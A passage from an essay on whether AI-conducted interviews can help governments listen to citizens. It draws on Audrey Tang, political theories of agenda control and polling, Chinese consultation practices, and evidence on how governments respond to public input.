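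The question was also about fellow Americans, not about whether participants felt heard by Congress. People who had just read and answered one another's ideas had good reason to say yes, and their answers did not depend on whether any member of Congress would read the report. The subject probably helped too, because it is easier to feel represented in a conversation about whether freedom matters than in one about who should pay more tax. The Napolitan Institute found that most participants agreed on the value of freedom and equality, with a small minority rejecting both.

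### Audrey Tang's conditions

Much of the thinking behind these projects comes from Taiwan. Anno credits Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister and now its cyber ambassador-at-large, as an inspiration. Tang helped set up vTaiwan, a public consultation process in which citizens, officials and interest groups worked on issues such as rules for ride-sharing companies. vTaiwan relied heavily on g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), a community of volunteer programmers.

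In an endorsement of Talk to the City, a program that organises large numbers of opinions, Tang recalled that in 2014 the g0v volunteers lacked the capacity to interview even a "mini public", a small group chosen to stand in for the whole population, and combine its ideas without losing nuance. *AOIのTTTCページにAudrey Tangのコメントがある* (2024) reproduces the endorsement, in which Tang also says that the cost of doing this has now fallen to "essentially zero". That is something of an exaggeration, since somebody still has to recruit the interviewees and often pay them. But the cost has fallen, and this is the reason for most of the enthusiasm for AI interviews.

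Tang does not think low-cost listening is enough. Tang (2026) argued in a July talk to builders of such tools in Tokyo that listening should start from the people's position rather than the policymaker's, and pay particular attention to those who have no voice. In Tang's view, people who give a lot of their time are also owed something in return, so officials cannot hand them a summary and propose to meet again in five years. Tang wants an "engagement contract", in which organisers commit beforehand to how people's words will be used and whom they will affect.

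Anno drew a similar lesson from a visit to Taiwan. He told an audience in 2025 that Join, the consultation platform Tang built within the government, lost users, engineering support and its "star" when she left office. He concluded that such platforms must work without a charismatic leader, and that people will tire of taking part unless they are shown the political actions that follow from their contributions.

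Tang's experience with g0v also suggests a reply to people who worry about who commissions the interviews. Volunteers in Taiwan have built alternative versions of government websites, which visitors can reach by changing the "o" in ".gov.tw" to a zero. If the volunteers' version is better, the government faces pressure to adopt it. Tang stresses that this works because making another version costs almost nothing.

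Cheaper interviews could let more groups ask their own questions. Verba worried that although anyone can answer a survey, only people with money can commission one and decide when to ask and what about. By Deng and colleagues' figures, a tenants' association could interview 150 neighbours for $5,000, and Team Mirai's free software might reduce the cost further. If a city interviewed tenants about "satisfaction with housing services", the association could run its own interviews about rent and evictions and publish both sets of findings. The city might ignore the association's results, but it would no longer have the only large collection of tenants' accounts.

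Tang's preferred tools, though, let citizens talk to each other. In *AI to Amplify Civic Participation*, Tang (2026) recommends Polis, the software that vTaiwan used for the ride-sharing dispute. Participants see each other's short statements and can agree, disagree or pass. They cannot reply, which removes the reward for clever insults, and the software highlights statements that people from opposing groups support. For Tang, the point is that the government does not control the conversation. One-to-one AI interviews include no such exchange unless the organisers add a further stage, as We the People did.

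Tang also distinguishes listening from mobilising support. New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, established an Office of Mass Engagement in January 2026 and promised to build feedback loops between residents and City Hall. Tang thinks it has so far mainly brought people to hearings and organised them behind the mayor's priorities. She would rather it listened systematically for what residents care about, whether or not that suits the government. An AI interviewer could do some of this listening if its interview guide left room for unwelcome answers.

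More broadly, in AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), Tang rejects a vision of democratic AI that puts humanity "into the loop of AI" and wants to put AI in the loop of humanity instead. In her Tokyo talk, she compared blind reliance on AI to sending a robot to the gym, where it can lift the weights but its owner gains no muscle and makes no friends. By that reasoning, a minister who has software conduct ten thousand interviews and reads one page of results hasn't listened much, and the citizens have had no practice working together. AI interviews would meet Tang's conditions if they were part of a longer process in which citizens talked to one another and officials had promised to respond.

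### Have governments tried it?

The best-documented mass AI interviews still come from a political party (Team Mirai's app), a company (Anthropic's study of 81,000 Claude users) and an institute (We the People, which the Napolitan Institute ran with Google's help). Governments may have less prominent AI interview projects, but their better-known projects use AI for other purposes.

In July 2025, Washington, DC tested deliberation.io, a platform from research groups at MIT and Stanford, to gather residents' opinions around a public listening session on AI. This came fairly close to AI interviewing, but the DC Office of the Chief Technology Officer's *Bowser Administration Announces First-of-Its-Kind AI Pilot Program of New Platform* (2025) describes large-scale dialogue between residents, without an AI interviewer. California invited state employees to its online forum, Engaged California,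 to discuss how to make government more efficient.

Japanese local governments have shown particular interest in broad listening. Iwate, a prefecture in the north, tested AI software that organises comments into an overview, according to the prefecture's *県民の多様な声の可視化をAIで支援する『ブロードリスニング』の検証結果について*. People had already given these comments by ordinary means, residents at workshops about happiness and schoolchildren in an earlier consultation. Gifu City began a trial in May 2026 with software that helps to collect as well as analyse residents' opinions, according to PR Times' *PoliPoli Gov (AI β version)* (2026), though the collection might be no more than an online form. Tang says Anno's campaign impressed Tokyo's governor, Yuriko Koike, enough that she brought him into GovTech Tokyo, the city's digital agency, to make broad listening part of its infrastructure.

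The lack of a well-documented government case matters for the argument because Verba was concerned with officials who owe every citizen equal consideration. Team Mirai can decide which voters to court, and Anthropic is free to interview only its customers. Governments can already use Team Mirai's software, which is open source. Sanders and Schneier report that Japan's governing Liberal Democratic Party has agreed to start using two of Team Mirai's apps. One explains bills before parliament and the other tracks political money, so neither is the AI interviewer.

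## The case that whoever asks the questions keeps the agenda

Verba defended surveys as the fairest way to hear from everyone, but he conceded that only people with money can commission one. Critics of AI interviews think that concession matters more than sampling. A transit agency could interview every resident of a city at length, report faithfully what they said, and still have chosen the topics beforehand. The critics' argument goes back to a dispute about power among American political scientists in the early 1960s, and later writers used it to criticize opinion polls.

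### Issues that never come up for a decision

Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, studied who ran New Haven by looking at decisions about urban redevelopment, public schools and party nominations. In *Who Governs?* (1961), he found that different people got their way on different issues and concluded that no single elite was in charge.

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz answered in a 1962 essay, "Two Faces of Power", that Dahl had studied only disputes that reached a decision. Powerful people might have kept other disputes from getting that far. Their example was a professor who dislikes a university policy and resolves to attack it at the next faculty meeting, but says nothing when it comes. He may be afraid of seeming disloyal, expect to be in a minority of one, or think that the university's procedures would bury his proposal. Someone who studied the university by counting votes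 at faculty meetings would conclude that everybody was happy with the policy.

A year later, in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) used the term "nondecision-making" for keeping decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. An interview guide can be one of those procedures. In the invented case of the cut bus line, the agency asked 3,000 people how satisfied they were with transport, but not whether it should bring back the late buses. The agency didn't have to turn the hospital cleaner down, because it had never invited her to ask for anything.

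Dahl came to treat control of the agenda as part of what democracy means. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), he argued that citizens need equal votes, a fair chance to make their views known, and the final say over which matters come up for decision. They need not draw up every agenda themselves, and they can leave matters to judges or administrators as long as they can take any of them back. By that criterion, a transit agency may write whatever interview guide it likes, provided residents have some other effective way to bring the late buses up for a decision.

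Steven Lukes went further in *Power: A Radical View* (1974), arguing that the most effective power shapes what people want, so that no grievance arises. He drew on Matthew Crenson's study of two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago acted against air pollution in 1949, but Gary, where U.S. Steel dominated the economy, did not act until 1962, although the company did little to resist openly. Lukes assumed that the people of Gary would rather not be poisoned.

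If Lukes is right, even a very open interview can miss a grievance. Suppose the cleaner has come to see taxi fares as a normal part of working evenings. If an interviewer asks about transport, she will say she is fairly satisfied. Asking what she would do if the buses ran later might help, but then it is hard to tell whether the interviewer has uncovered a grievance or planted one.

Unasked questions are hard to interpret as evidence. *Nondecisions and Power*, a 1975 critique, objected that Bachrach and Baratz's approach does not help empirical research and fails to separate issues that somebody covertly suppresses from issues that drop out through a general bias in the system. An omission can even reflect the public's power. Bachrach and Baratz point out that a President who sends Congress only the bills it likes will see them all pass without having any power over Congress. In the same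 way, an agency might avoid asking about closing a whole bus route because it knows residents would be furious. So a gap in an interview guide proves little until someone compares the guide with an independent record of what was troubling people, much as Crenson compared two cities.

### Which questions pollsters asked

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu made a comparison of this kind. Bourdieu (1973), in *Public Opinion Does Not Exist*, set aside the usual complaint about unrepresentative samples, which he thought hardly applied to the polling institutes of his day. Even a technically perfect poll, he argued, rests on three assumptions:

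- Everyone can have an opinion.
- All opinions have the same value.
- Everyone agrees on which questions are worth asking.

Bourdieu had figures to show that people do not simply agree on which questions to ask. His team searched the files of French polling institutes and found fewer than 20 questions about education from 1960 to 1963, but more than 200 from the period after the student protests and strikes of May 1968. French parents presumably cared about their children's schools in 1961 too, but education had not yet become a problem for the government. The pollsters also asked very often whether politics should enter secondary schools, and very rarely whether to change the curriculum or teaching methods. Bourdieu concluded that the questions mostly reflected what people in power wanted to know.

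Bourdieu examined the assumption that everyone has an opinion by looking at the people who gave no answer. Women left more questions unanswered than men, and the gap widened as the questions became more political. Less educated people were more likely to skip questions that called for knowledge. On moral questions, such as whether to punish children, the rate of non-answers hardly differed between social classes. Whoever reports a poll can leave out the non-answers, which can change the result considerably. In Bourdieu's invented example, 20 percent of people support the government, 50 percent oppose it and 30 percent do not answer. Without the non-answers, opposition rises to 71 percent.

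An AI interviewer can do much better here. Someone who says she doesn't follow politics can still describe what has gone wrong at her daughter's school, and the interviewer can ask her to say more. Bourdieu thought the first task in reading any poll was to find out which question people believed they were answering, since many had never considered the one they were asked. An AI interviewer can find this out during the interview by asking a follow-up question.

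Bourdieu's doubts about the equal value of opinions concern their political force. He wrote that an education minister responds far more to telephone calls from deans and heads of elite colleges than to a poll. This does not contradict Verba, who argued that officials *ought* to give everyone's needs equal consideration, whatever force stands behind them. Bourdieu also argued that in a real dispute people choose between groups that have already taken positions, whereas a pollster questions each person alone. An AI interviewer does the same, for longer. His suggested remedy was to set out the positions of actual groups and let people place themselves among them, even though this breaks the rule of neutral wording. An AI interviewer could easily explain what the tenants' association and the landlords each want, but the commissioning body would still decide which groups to include.

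Open answers do very little to remove the assumption that everyone agrees on which questions to ask. Anthropic's 80,508 interviewees could describe their vision for AI in any words they liked, but nobody had asked them whether that was the topic to discuss.

### How polling changed public opinion

The American political scientist Benjamin Ginsberg makes a broader case against polling in *Les sondages et la transformation de l'opinion publique* (2001), a French translation of a chapter from his book *The Captive Public* (1986). He accepts that polls represent people more accurately than letters, protests or self-appointed spokesmen do, but argues that polling changed opinion in four ways. Pollsters now solicit opinions that people used to volunteer. Officials measure attitudes instead of inferring opinion from behaviour. Opinion, which used to belong to organised groups, now belongs to individuals.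 And people respond to what somebody else wants to know rather than asserting what they want to say.

**From volunteered to solicited opinion.** Before polls, people had to spend their own time, effort or money to make their opinions heard, so officials mostly heard from those with strong views. Ginsberg remarks that people who think nobody should worry too much about abortion rarely march on Washington. Pollsters take on that effort and expense, so weakly held opinions are as likely to be heard as strong ones. Polled opinion therefore puts less pressure on a government, and Ginsberg calls it a "collective statement of permission". Richard Nixon's administration used polls this way when it answered protesters by appealing to a "silent majority", many of whom were silent because they had no firm opinion.

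AI interviews, like polls, gather opinions by asking for them. They do recover some of what polls lose, because a person who talks for half an hour usually shows how much she cares. But an official could still cite 3,000 mostly contented interviewees to counter a petition with 400 signatures, as Nixon's spokesmen did with polls. Whether that would be unfair depends on the subject. The poor families Verba described campaigned little for their benefits because they lacked the means, so asking for their views corrected a bias. When people stay silent because they don't much care, counting them equally obscures the views of those who do.

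In London on 27 April 1831, crowds who wanted electoral reform demanded that householders put lights in their windows. They broke the windows of those who refused, even when the Duke of Wellington's servants fired over their heads. Polls let a government learn people's attitudes before they act on them, and it can then change its policy or try to change those attitudes. Ginsberg retells the case of an American conservation agency whose projects in the South faced hostility and sabotage. The agency learned from surveys that its projects had disrupted the communities' way of life. It continued them anyway and used the findings to persuade people of the projects' value.

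In *The Perils of Polling*, Ginsberg gives a more recent example. Opponents of the American estate tax, which affected the wealthiest 2 percent, spent years on polling and publicity against what they called the "death tax". In one poll afterwards, 77 percent of respondents believed the tax affected all Americans. Congress voted in 2001 to eliminate the tax, with public support.

AI interviews take this change further than polls did. An agency can learn from a poll that 40 percent of people object, but from interviews it can also learn why they object, which examples they think of and what might reassure them. This detail is as useful for writing an advertisement as for improving a bus timetable, and the interviewee cannot tell which she is helping with.

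**From groups to individuals.** Politicians used to learn what workers thought by asking union leaders, whose knowledge gave them influence. In 1947, union leaders condemned the Taft–Hartley bill, which restricted unions, as a "slave labor" law. Polls suggested that union members cared much less about it, and Ginsberg says this encouraged legislators with many union voters to vote for the bill and later to override President Truman's veto. He thinks the polls probably gave a truer picture of workers' beliefs than union leaders did. But the polls also left workers with less influence, because organisation was their main counter to their opponents' money and position.

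Yet Ginsberg's own history contains a good argument for asking individuals. In New York's mayoral campaign of 1894, a committee of the city's most prominent citizens campaigned vigorously for better public baths and toilets. The committee seems not to have grasped that the country was in a severe depression, with mass unemployment. It would have learned this from a few hundred AI interviews. Working-class parties already understood it because they had people in every neighbourhood, and Ginsberg thinks polls mattered historically because they let parties without such roots catch up.

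One-to-one AI interviews do not reverse this change and may deepen it. A long, responsive conversation with software could replace some of the conversations people now have with a shop steward or a tenants' organiser, who would introduce them to others with the same problem. But a union could also use AI to interview its own members and strengthen its claim to speak for them.

**From assertion to response.** People who write an angry letter choose what to be angry about. In a poll, the sponsor chooses. To show the difference, Ginsberg went through the questions that Gallup put to Americans in two turbulent years:

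| | 1970 | 1971 |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup questions in total | 162 | 194 |
| On race relations | 2 | 2 |
| On Vietnam policy | About 5 percent | Not given |
| On student protest | Not given | 0 |
| On elections and candidates | Not given | 42 |
| Major events that year | At least 44 anti-war protests and about 40 outbreaks of racial violence | 35 racial disturbances and 36 student protests or episodes of student violence |

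Anyone who knew the country only through these questions would have thought Americans cared mainly about who would win the next election. The mismatch with the protests is striking, but protests are a poor measure of what the whole public cares about, as Ginsberg's own point about strong opinions implies. Since the 1930s, Gallup had also asked Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words, and those answers would be a fairer measure.

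AI interviews help most where closed questions leave no room for people to raise other subjects. If an AI interviewer had asked a student about the President's performance in 1971, she could have talked about the war, the police or the shootings at Kent State the year before, and the interviewer could have asked follow-up questions. Still, she would have been answering a question about the President. If the researchers had then coded her answer only as approval or disapproval, they would have discarded everything she had added.

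### Choosing the moment

People who complain choose when to do it, and a good part of their influence comes from choosing well. In an AI interview programme, the commissioning body chooses the timing instead, even if the questions are open. It can ask before people with a grievance have organised, ask after it has made the decision, or stop asking.

Asking early lets a government deal with discontent while it is still scattered. According to Ginsberg, Poland's communist government learned from surveys in the 1950s that many young people were strongly religious, and it responded with a large programme of anti-religious indoctrination. He says the commission that investigated the American riots of the 1960s similarly studied surveys of Black Americans' attitudes and proposed programmes to change those attitudes rather than the institutions that people had rioted against. That is a harsh reading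 of a commission that blamed white racism and called for major spending on jobs, housing and schools. He also admits that Poland's later surveys did not prevent unrest.

Asking early can also be considerate. If the transit agency had interviewed passengers before it cut the late buses, it might have learned about the hospital shifts and kept the buses running, and nobody would have had to spend their evenings collecting signatures. This depends on the agency still being able and willing to change its mind. Six months after the cut, it would mostly learn from the same interviews how people are coping.

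Asking about a decision after it has taken effect can also make it look more popular than it was. By then, some of the people it harmed have moved away or changed jobs and no longer use the service. An interview programme that recruited passengers on board would miss the 55 of the 90 late-bus riders who disappeared from the fare data.

The power to stop asking gets less attention, perhaps because its use leaves little evidence. A council has to ignore an unwelcome petition in public, but it can let an interview programme lapse if it dislikes the answers, and few people will miss a report they were never promised. Low cost also makes it tempting to run several small rounds and publicise the one with the most favourable results. Statistical offices guard against similar suspicions by announcing the release dates of unemployment figures well in advance. A commissioning body could likewise commit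 to holding interviews every March and publishing the results in May, whatever they are.

### Consultation in China

China's example supports the critics' argument because it suggests that a government can consult people without giving up control. In *Authoritarian Deliberation*, He and Warren (2011) distinguish democracy from deliberation, although the two usually go together. Democracy gives people powers, such as votes and rights, over matters that affect them. Deliberation is communication in which people influence one another by persuasion. A government can therefore invite deliberation, and even be persuaded by it, while keeping all the power to decide.

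Six years later, *Authoritarian Deliberation in China* (He and Warren, 2017) reported that such consultation had grown while the state became more repressive. A legal database held 193 official documents on public hearings from major cities for 2001, 1,833 for 2010 and 1,476 for 2016. The subjects had also become more serious. In 2005, co-author Baogang He proposed that citizens' juries examine petitions against officials, but participants at a workshop in Beijing dismissed the idea as too idealistic. A decade later, several local governments had set up such juries, and people were debating land seizures, demolition and compensation at public forums. Over the same period, the Communist Party under Xi Jinping put more pressure on dissidents and universities.

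The political elite chooses the subject and place of these consultations and tries to keep them from spreading to topics it has not approved. The consultations give it information that subordinates might not pass on, and protection from blame. He and Warren explain that an official who says "we decide" instead of "I decide" shares responsibility for a painful choice with the citizens. Consultation also draws complaints into channels the Party controls. In Aitu County in the north-east, they report, citizens' juries substantially reduced the number of petitioners. The juries may have settled people's grievances, or people may have given up, and researchers disagree about whether public deliberation reduces petitions at all.

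Some of these processes give citizens some real control over an agenda. In Yanjin County, a budgeting process introduced in 2013 lets randomly selected citizens and elected representatives propose new items and decide by majority vote. Petitioners in the city of Haining can choose their jurors from a pool of a hundred. Both groups have more control than Anthropic's interviewees had, but only over the county budget or an individual dispute.

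He and Warren think consultation could eventually make China more democratic, because people who get used to having a say are hard to silence again. They know of no country where this has happened, and they expected consultation to strengthen the regime in the short term. Teets, in *Listening and Learning*, is sceptical even about consultation's effect on policy under Xi. Expert testimony seems to influence draft policies most, public comments less, and Teets thinks the legitimacy consultation produces is fragile.

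None of these consultations used an AI interviewer, but an authoritarian government might well prefer one. Aitu County once broadcast a live debate about compensation between villagers and local leaders, so the villagers and everyone watching could hear what each villager said. Separate interviews would give the leaders the same complaints without letting other villagers or the public hear them. The comparison with democracies is limited, because a council in Ohio or Osaka that leaves late buses out of its interviews still faces newspapers, opposition parties and the next election, any of which can put the buses back on the agenda.

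### Can anyone else change the questions?

Defenders of AI interviews can fairly object that every forum has somebody who sets the agenda, such as a committee chair, newspaper editor or party leader. The residents who organised the bus petition decided to ask for two late buses, and a neighbour who wanted lower fares could only sign or not sign. Bourdieu also applied his criticism to elections, because a vote reduces to one question what would take two hundred to explore properly.

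So it is not enough to object that a commissioning body writes the questions. It is more useful to compare how easily others can raise what it left out. In an election, someone who thinks every party is ignoring an issue can stand for office, as Takahiro Anno did in Tokyo. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, argue that where debate is sufficiently open, people will propose a wide enough range of policies, and that a lack of imagination is probably not what holds democratic politics back. If so, a narrow interview guide does limited damage as long as the interviews remain one channel among many.

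They might not remain so if officials come to trust them above everything else. Ginsberg observes that when polls and other signs of public opinion disagree, people nearly always believe the polls. During the impeachment of Bill Clinton, Republican leaders cited letters and phone calls in favour of removing him, but nearly every commentator sided with the polls, which showed the opposite. The commentators may well have been right. But ten thousand interviews, with quotations, would carry at least as much authority as a poll, including on subjects where the guide had left out the main complaint.

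Another reply is that an AI interviewer can depart from its prepared questions. If twenty people bring up late buses, the software can ask each of them for details, whereas a questionnaire can ask about buses only if its author anticipated the subject. Lazar and Manuali describe a project by Rappler, a news organisation in the Philippines, in which a language model asked focus-group participants questions and follow-ups, then drafted policy ideas from the conversation for them to vote on. This process could turn a remark that nobody had planned for into a proposal.

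Adaptive probes improve on polls, but they are better for exploring a topic in depth than for moving to a new one. If an interviewee mentions late buses, a model instructed to learn about satisfaction will tend to ask how the late buses affect satisfaction. Each probe also applies to only one conversation, so the next interviewee starts from the original questions unless someone revises the guide. Some projects go further and let participants set the topics.

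A published guide would do more to answer the critics. Nobody can prove that an official privately decided to avoid a subject, but anyone could read the guide. Journalists could compare it with petitions, complaints and speeches at council meetings, and list what was missing, as Bourdieu did with the files of the polling institutes. That would also partly answer the complaint that nondecisions are impossible to study. The commissioning body would have to release the model's full instructions, including any topics it must avoid, because the main questions alone don't show these. Outsiders could tell from three people's transcripts that Anthropic's interviewer asked about hopes before concerns, but not what else the guide contained.

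Publishing the interview guide before the interviews is far more useful than publishing it afterwards, because critics can still get a question added. They also need someone who has to listen to them. In Alnemr and Weymouth's published conversation, *Democracy and Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Nardine Alnemr says that one radical proposal, to have AI agents vote on people's behalf, is dangerous because its designers are so isolated from the people their decisions affect. An interview guide that three analysts write in an office and post on a website has a milder form of the same problem.

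Bourdieu wanted political parties to help people become "the producers, not of their answers, but of their questions". A transit agency could take a small step in that direction by posting its draft interview guide for a month and letting the residents of the estate add a question about restoring the late buses. To meet Dahl's standard, the residents would need a way to get the buses onto the board's agenda even if the agency refused to ask about them.

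## The case that governments lack reasons to act, not information

Suppose the transit agency did let residents add their question, and learned from 3,000 AI interviews that most people wanted the late buses back. The board could still leave the timetable alone, because the two late buses cost money, few people rode them, and no board member expects to lose a seat over the decision. Some critics therefore think that people arguing about samples and agendas overrate listening, since governments that ignore the public usually already know what it wants.

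Berliner, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, applies this argument to AI in *What AI Can't Do for Democracy*. He accepts that representatives respond so poorly partly because they misjudge what the public needs. But he thinks the deeper cause is the distribution of power, and that hearing from many more citizens will do little where policymakers have "no incentive to do what citizens say". He adds that consultation can distract people from other problems by creating a "veneer of legitimacy".

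Berliner accepts that public input can be useful when somebody in government already wants the answer. A city trying to resolve complaints, or an agency drafting a rule, can learn of problems and solutions that its staff had missed. Even then, he thinks AI helps with only some kinds of learning, because others need human attention and knowledge of the local context. For instance, software could count how many tenants mention a broken lift, but it might take a housing officer who knows the building to see why the tenants on one floor never complain.

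Beth Noveck, New Jersey's first Chief AI Strategist, is one of the optimists Berliner answers. In *Democracy has a listening problem. These AI tools could actually help*, she agrees that institutions have often designed consultations as public relations rather than as a way to share power. But she traces this to a long-standing belief among scholars and policymakers that ordinary people lack the time and competence to take part. If she is right, good interviews could help, because officials who read thoughtful answers might revise their opinion of the public. Interviews would help much less if officials already know that people have a point but would lose money, allies or votes by acting on it.

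### What separate interviews leave out

*AI Has a Democracy Problem* (Eubanks, 2025), a review of Schneier and Sanders's book in *Nature*, objects to the book's premise that democracy is an information system. The political scientist Henry Farrell, who has developed a similar criticism with Hahrie Han, explains in *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* why engineers find that premise attractive. He draws on Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation*, which examines the theory that an assembly should resemble the nation as a map resembles the land, so that a good representative gives accurate information about the people. Engineers know how to make such a map more accurate. But under this theory, representatives need no authority to decide anything and do not have to answer to the public afterwards.

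Farrell's example is a 2023 call from OpenAI for experiments in democratic decisions about how AI systems should behave. The company wanted representative groups of people to deliberate on questions such as when an AI system should criticise public figures. It did not ask who should decide on the release of new models or who should get the money, and it said the results would not be binding for now. Farrell thinks many people who work on such projects are sincere, but he points out that whoever convenes a citizens' panel can ignore its inconvenient conclusions. Whoever commissions AI interviews can do the same, and the people interviewed, unlike panel members, do not meet one another.

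Farrell and Han see democracy as a struggle over power and resources, which can produce fairer results and civil peace when it goes well. People take part mainly through groups, such as unions, churches and parties, and often work out what they want by acting with others. But an AI interview programme treats each person's opinion as complete when the conversation ends.

If the transit agency published how many interviewees had mentioned the late buses, the hospital cleaner would learn that others shared her problem, but not who they were. If they did meet, they would still have to agree on what to ask for. One might want a bus at ten, another at eleven, and a third might prefer help with taxi fares. An AI interviewer can record all three requests, but it cannot get the three people to agree on one. If they do agree, they can give the board a reason to act by offering to support the agency's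 next budget request if it meets their demand, or threatening to campaign against the request if it doesn't.

ISAIAH, a multi-faith organising group in Minnesota, has had to reach such agreements with much more at stake. Its members include churches, Islamic centres, working-class rural groups, Black barbershops and some 500 child-care centres, and its organisers meet for four hours every other Monday. When the US Supreme Court overturned the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, ISAIAH's progressive Christians were furious, while the Muslim coalition, the barbershops and parts of the rural membership supported the ruling. The groups stayed together after difficult discussions, and the next year they helped win a large package of social legislation when their allies had a one-vote majority in the state Senate.

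Interviews with every member in the summer of 2022 would have given an accurate picture of a coalition about to split. They would have recorded what members thought about abortion, but not what they would accept to keep an alliance they had spent years building.

ISAIAH is a success story, but organised groups can also do great damage, as civic associations in Weimar Germany did when they helped the Nazis rise. Groups also leave people out, such as the poor families in Verba's study, and a government that responds only to organised pressure will keep neglecting them. So even if Farrell and Han are right about how people win, there is still a case for interviewing people nobody has organised.

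### The same request, with and without a threat

An experiment in China came close to separating the effect of information from the effect of pressure. Chen, Pan and Xu (2016) tested how 2,103 county governments responded to citizens' demands online. Some messages added a threat of collective action, and others a threat to report the county to higher levels of government. According to China Data Lab's *Exploring Why Authoritarian Regimes Are Responsive to Ordinary Citizens*, 23 percent of counties replied to the plain request, 31 percent to the threat of collective action, and 30 percent to the threat of being reported. Each threat increased replies by about a third.

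This supports Berliner, since the threats gave officials no new information about what the writer needed. Yet nearly a quarter of counties replied without any threat, and a reply does not mean that policy changed. The threat to complain to the county's superiors also worked about as well as the threat of collective action, so one person acting alone can evidently put pressure on officials whose superiors might punish them. Organisation can give a government a reason to act, but so might an ombudsman, a court or a legal duty to respond.

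Digital feedback platforms are a closer parallel to AI interviews, because they too made it easy for large numbers of people to tell governments what was wrong. Peixoto and Fox (2016) reviewed such platforms for the World Bank. More than half the cases got little response from the institutions concerned, according to a summary by the Open Government Partnership, an international body that promotes open government. Several platforms attracted more users than expected and still got no response. Peixoto and Fox found no single factor that reliably made governments respond, but most of the platforms that got results involved the government directly in some way. A large number of interviews is therefore a poor guide to whether a government will act.

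AI might still help people put pressure on governments. *The Algorithmic Hand* (2025) accepts that AI cannot create a commitment to democracy where none exists, but suggests that it could make it easier for citizens to coordinate and harder for institutions to ignore them. For instance, an AI interviewer could end by asking the cleaner whether she wants to meet others who mentioned the late buses. A tenants' association or a union would have good reason to include that question, but a transit agency would have reason to leave it out, because it would be paying to organise its own opponents.

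### What people expect when a government asks

Most people do not expect much from consultations. The OECD's *Political voice, barriers to participation and implications for trust in government* (2026) reports on a 2025 survey in 33 of its member countries. On average, 32 percent of people thought it likely that their government would adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation. The survey also asked how much influence various actions have on what government does when "people like you" take them:

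| Action | Share who see moderate or significant influence |
|---|---|
| Voting in an election | 68% |
| Striking | 43% |
| Creating or signing a petition | 43% |
| Taking part in a public consultation | 39% |
| Protesting | 37% |
| Attending a town hall meeting | 35% |

People rate voting as by far the most effective action on the list, and it is the only one that can directly remove a politician from office. That fits the view that officials respond to incentives. But people rate strikes and petitions only slightly above consultations, and protests slightly below them, so they do not seem to think collective action in general is much more effective than answering a government's questions.

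These figures measure expectations, and people can be wrong about how their governments behave. Only 8 percent had taken part in a public consultation in the previous year, so most were not judging from recent experience. Expectations have also improved slightly. In the OECD's *Views of government decision making on complex policy issues and trust* (2026), 39 percent thought a government would change a policy that most people opposed. That share had risen by three percentage points since 2023 in the 17 countries with comparable data.

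When the OECD asked respondents what stops people like them from having a say, 40 percent said elected officials do not care what they want. 28 percent said they had no opportunities to talk with officials, 21 percent cited a lack of time for politics and 19 percent a lack of money. AI interviews could help people who are short of time, but they would not make officials care what people want. Only about 15 percent said they lacked networks or organisations they could use. This counts against Farrell and Han's argument, although people who have never belonged to an effective group may not realise what they are missing.

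Michael Neblo, a political scientist at Ohio State University, made a similar diagnosis of the US Congress in *The Future of Constituent Engagement* (2025). He estimated that only about one American in seven had contacted their representative in the past year. He surveyed 1,001 adults, and among those who had not made contact, more than 40 percent believed that members of Congress did not care about their concerns, and about 35 percent thought members would not change their minds. Neblo concluded that people stay silent mostly out of frustration rather than apathy. More than 70 percent of all respondents said that people like them would want to discuss important issues with members, though he warned that people tend to exaggerate how much they will take part.

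His figures are also consistent with the opposite view. More than 47 percent of the people who had not contacted a congressional office found it too difficult or time-consuming, a larger share than thought members did not care. Easier ways to get in touch should bring in some of them, but they might not choose AI. Only 21 percent of respondents thought an AI chatbot on a member's website would be effective, and it was the only one of eight proposed activities that most people were not inclined to try. Neblo asked about a chatbot in general, and people might feel differently about an interviewer that asked for their views and passed them on.

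Neblo wants AI to be "a subsidy for human attention, not a substitute". Software would handle routine requests, such as a missing Social Security check or a tour of the Capitol, and staff would use the saved time to arrange online town halls where members talk with their constituents. In the town halls he and his colleagues have run, 94 percent of participants called the experience very valuable for democracy and said they would do it again. Neblo helped design these events, and participants' satisfaction does not prove that a member voted differently. But constituents do at least meet the member who casts the vote, and can ask her to explain herself in front of others.

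### Comments that governments asked for and did not use

How governments have handled ordinary written comments is better evidence than people's expectations. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examined how three governments consulted the public about AI in 2023 and 2024. The United States received 326 comments on AI models whose weights anyone can download, Colombia received 73 on a national AI roadmap, and Australia received 510 on responsible AI.

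Colombia gave people just over a week to comment and published its final roadmap six days later. The science ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that its staff had analysed the comments and incorporated relevant ones. But the researchers found that the final document kept the draft's structure and content and identified no changes that came from the public. The American agency put nine main questions and 52 sub-questions to the public, then published a report that did not show how the answers had influenced it.

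Australia did more. It held a virtual town hall and round tables, then published a response that matched people's concerns to specific measures, including a temporary expert group to advise on safeguards. Aaronson and Moreno still concluded that none of the three governments was truly responsive.

That verdict seems harsh on Australia. The other two governments left no visible record of any influence, which doesn't quite prove that the comments had none. They may also have had good reasons to hesitate. More than half of Colombia's respondents were academics, and a ministry could reasonably decline to rewrite a national plan for 42 academics. A large programme of AI interviews with a random sample would have removed that excuse. But the ministry didn't need AI to digest what people had said, because one official can read 73 comments in a day or two.

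Eric Gordon, who has spent nearly two decades helping officials bring people to public meetings with games, art and theatre, has seen the same thing in American local government. In *Governments Can Use AI to Repair Public Trust*, Gordon (2026) writes that once governments have collected people's views, "they are not inclined to do anything with it". In his experience, officials gain political power by holding a meeting but very little by analysing what people said there. They also fear that listening will make them answerable for more than they can deliver.

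Gordon is reporting his experience rather than a count of cities, and his two explanations have different implications for AI. If meeting notes go unread because it would take someone three weeks to go through them, AI could do most of that work in minutes. If officials are afraid of what they would have to promise after reading them, they might prefer not to commission a quick and accurate summary, because they could no longer say that nobody has had time to read the notes.

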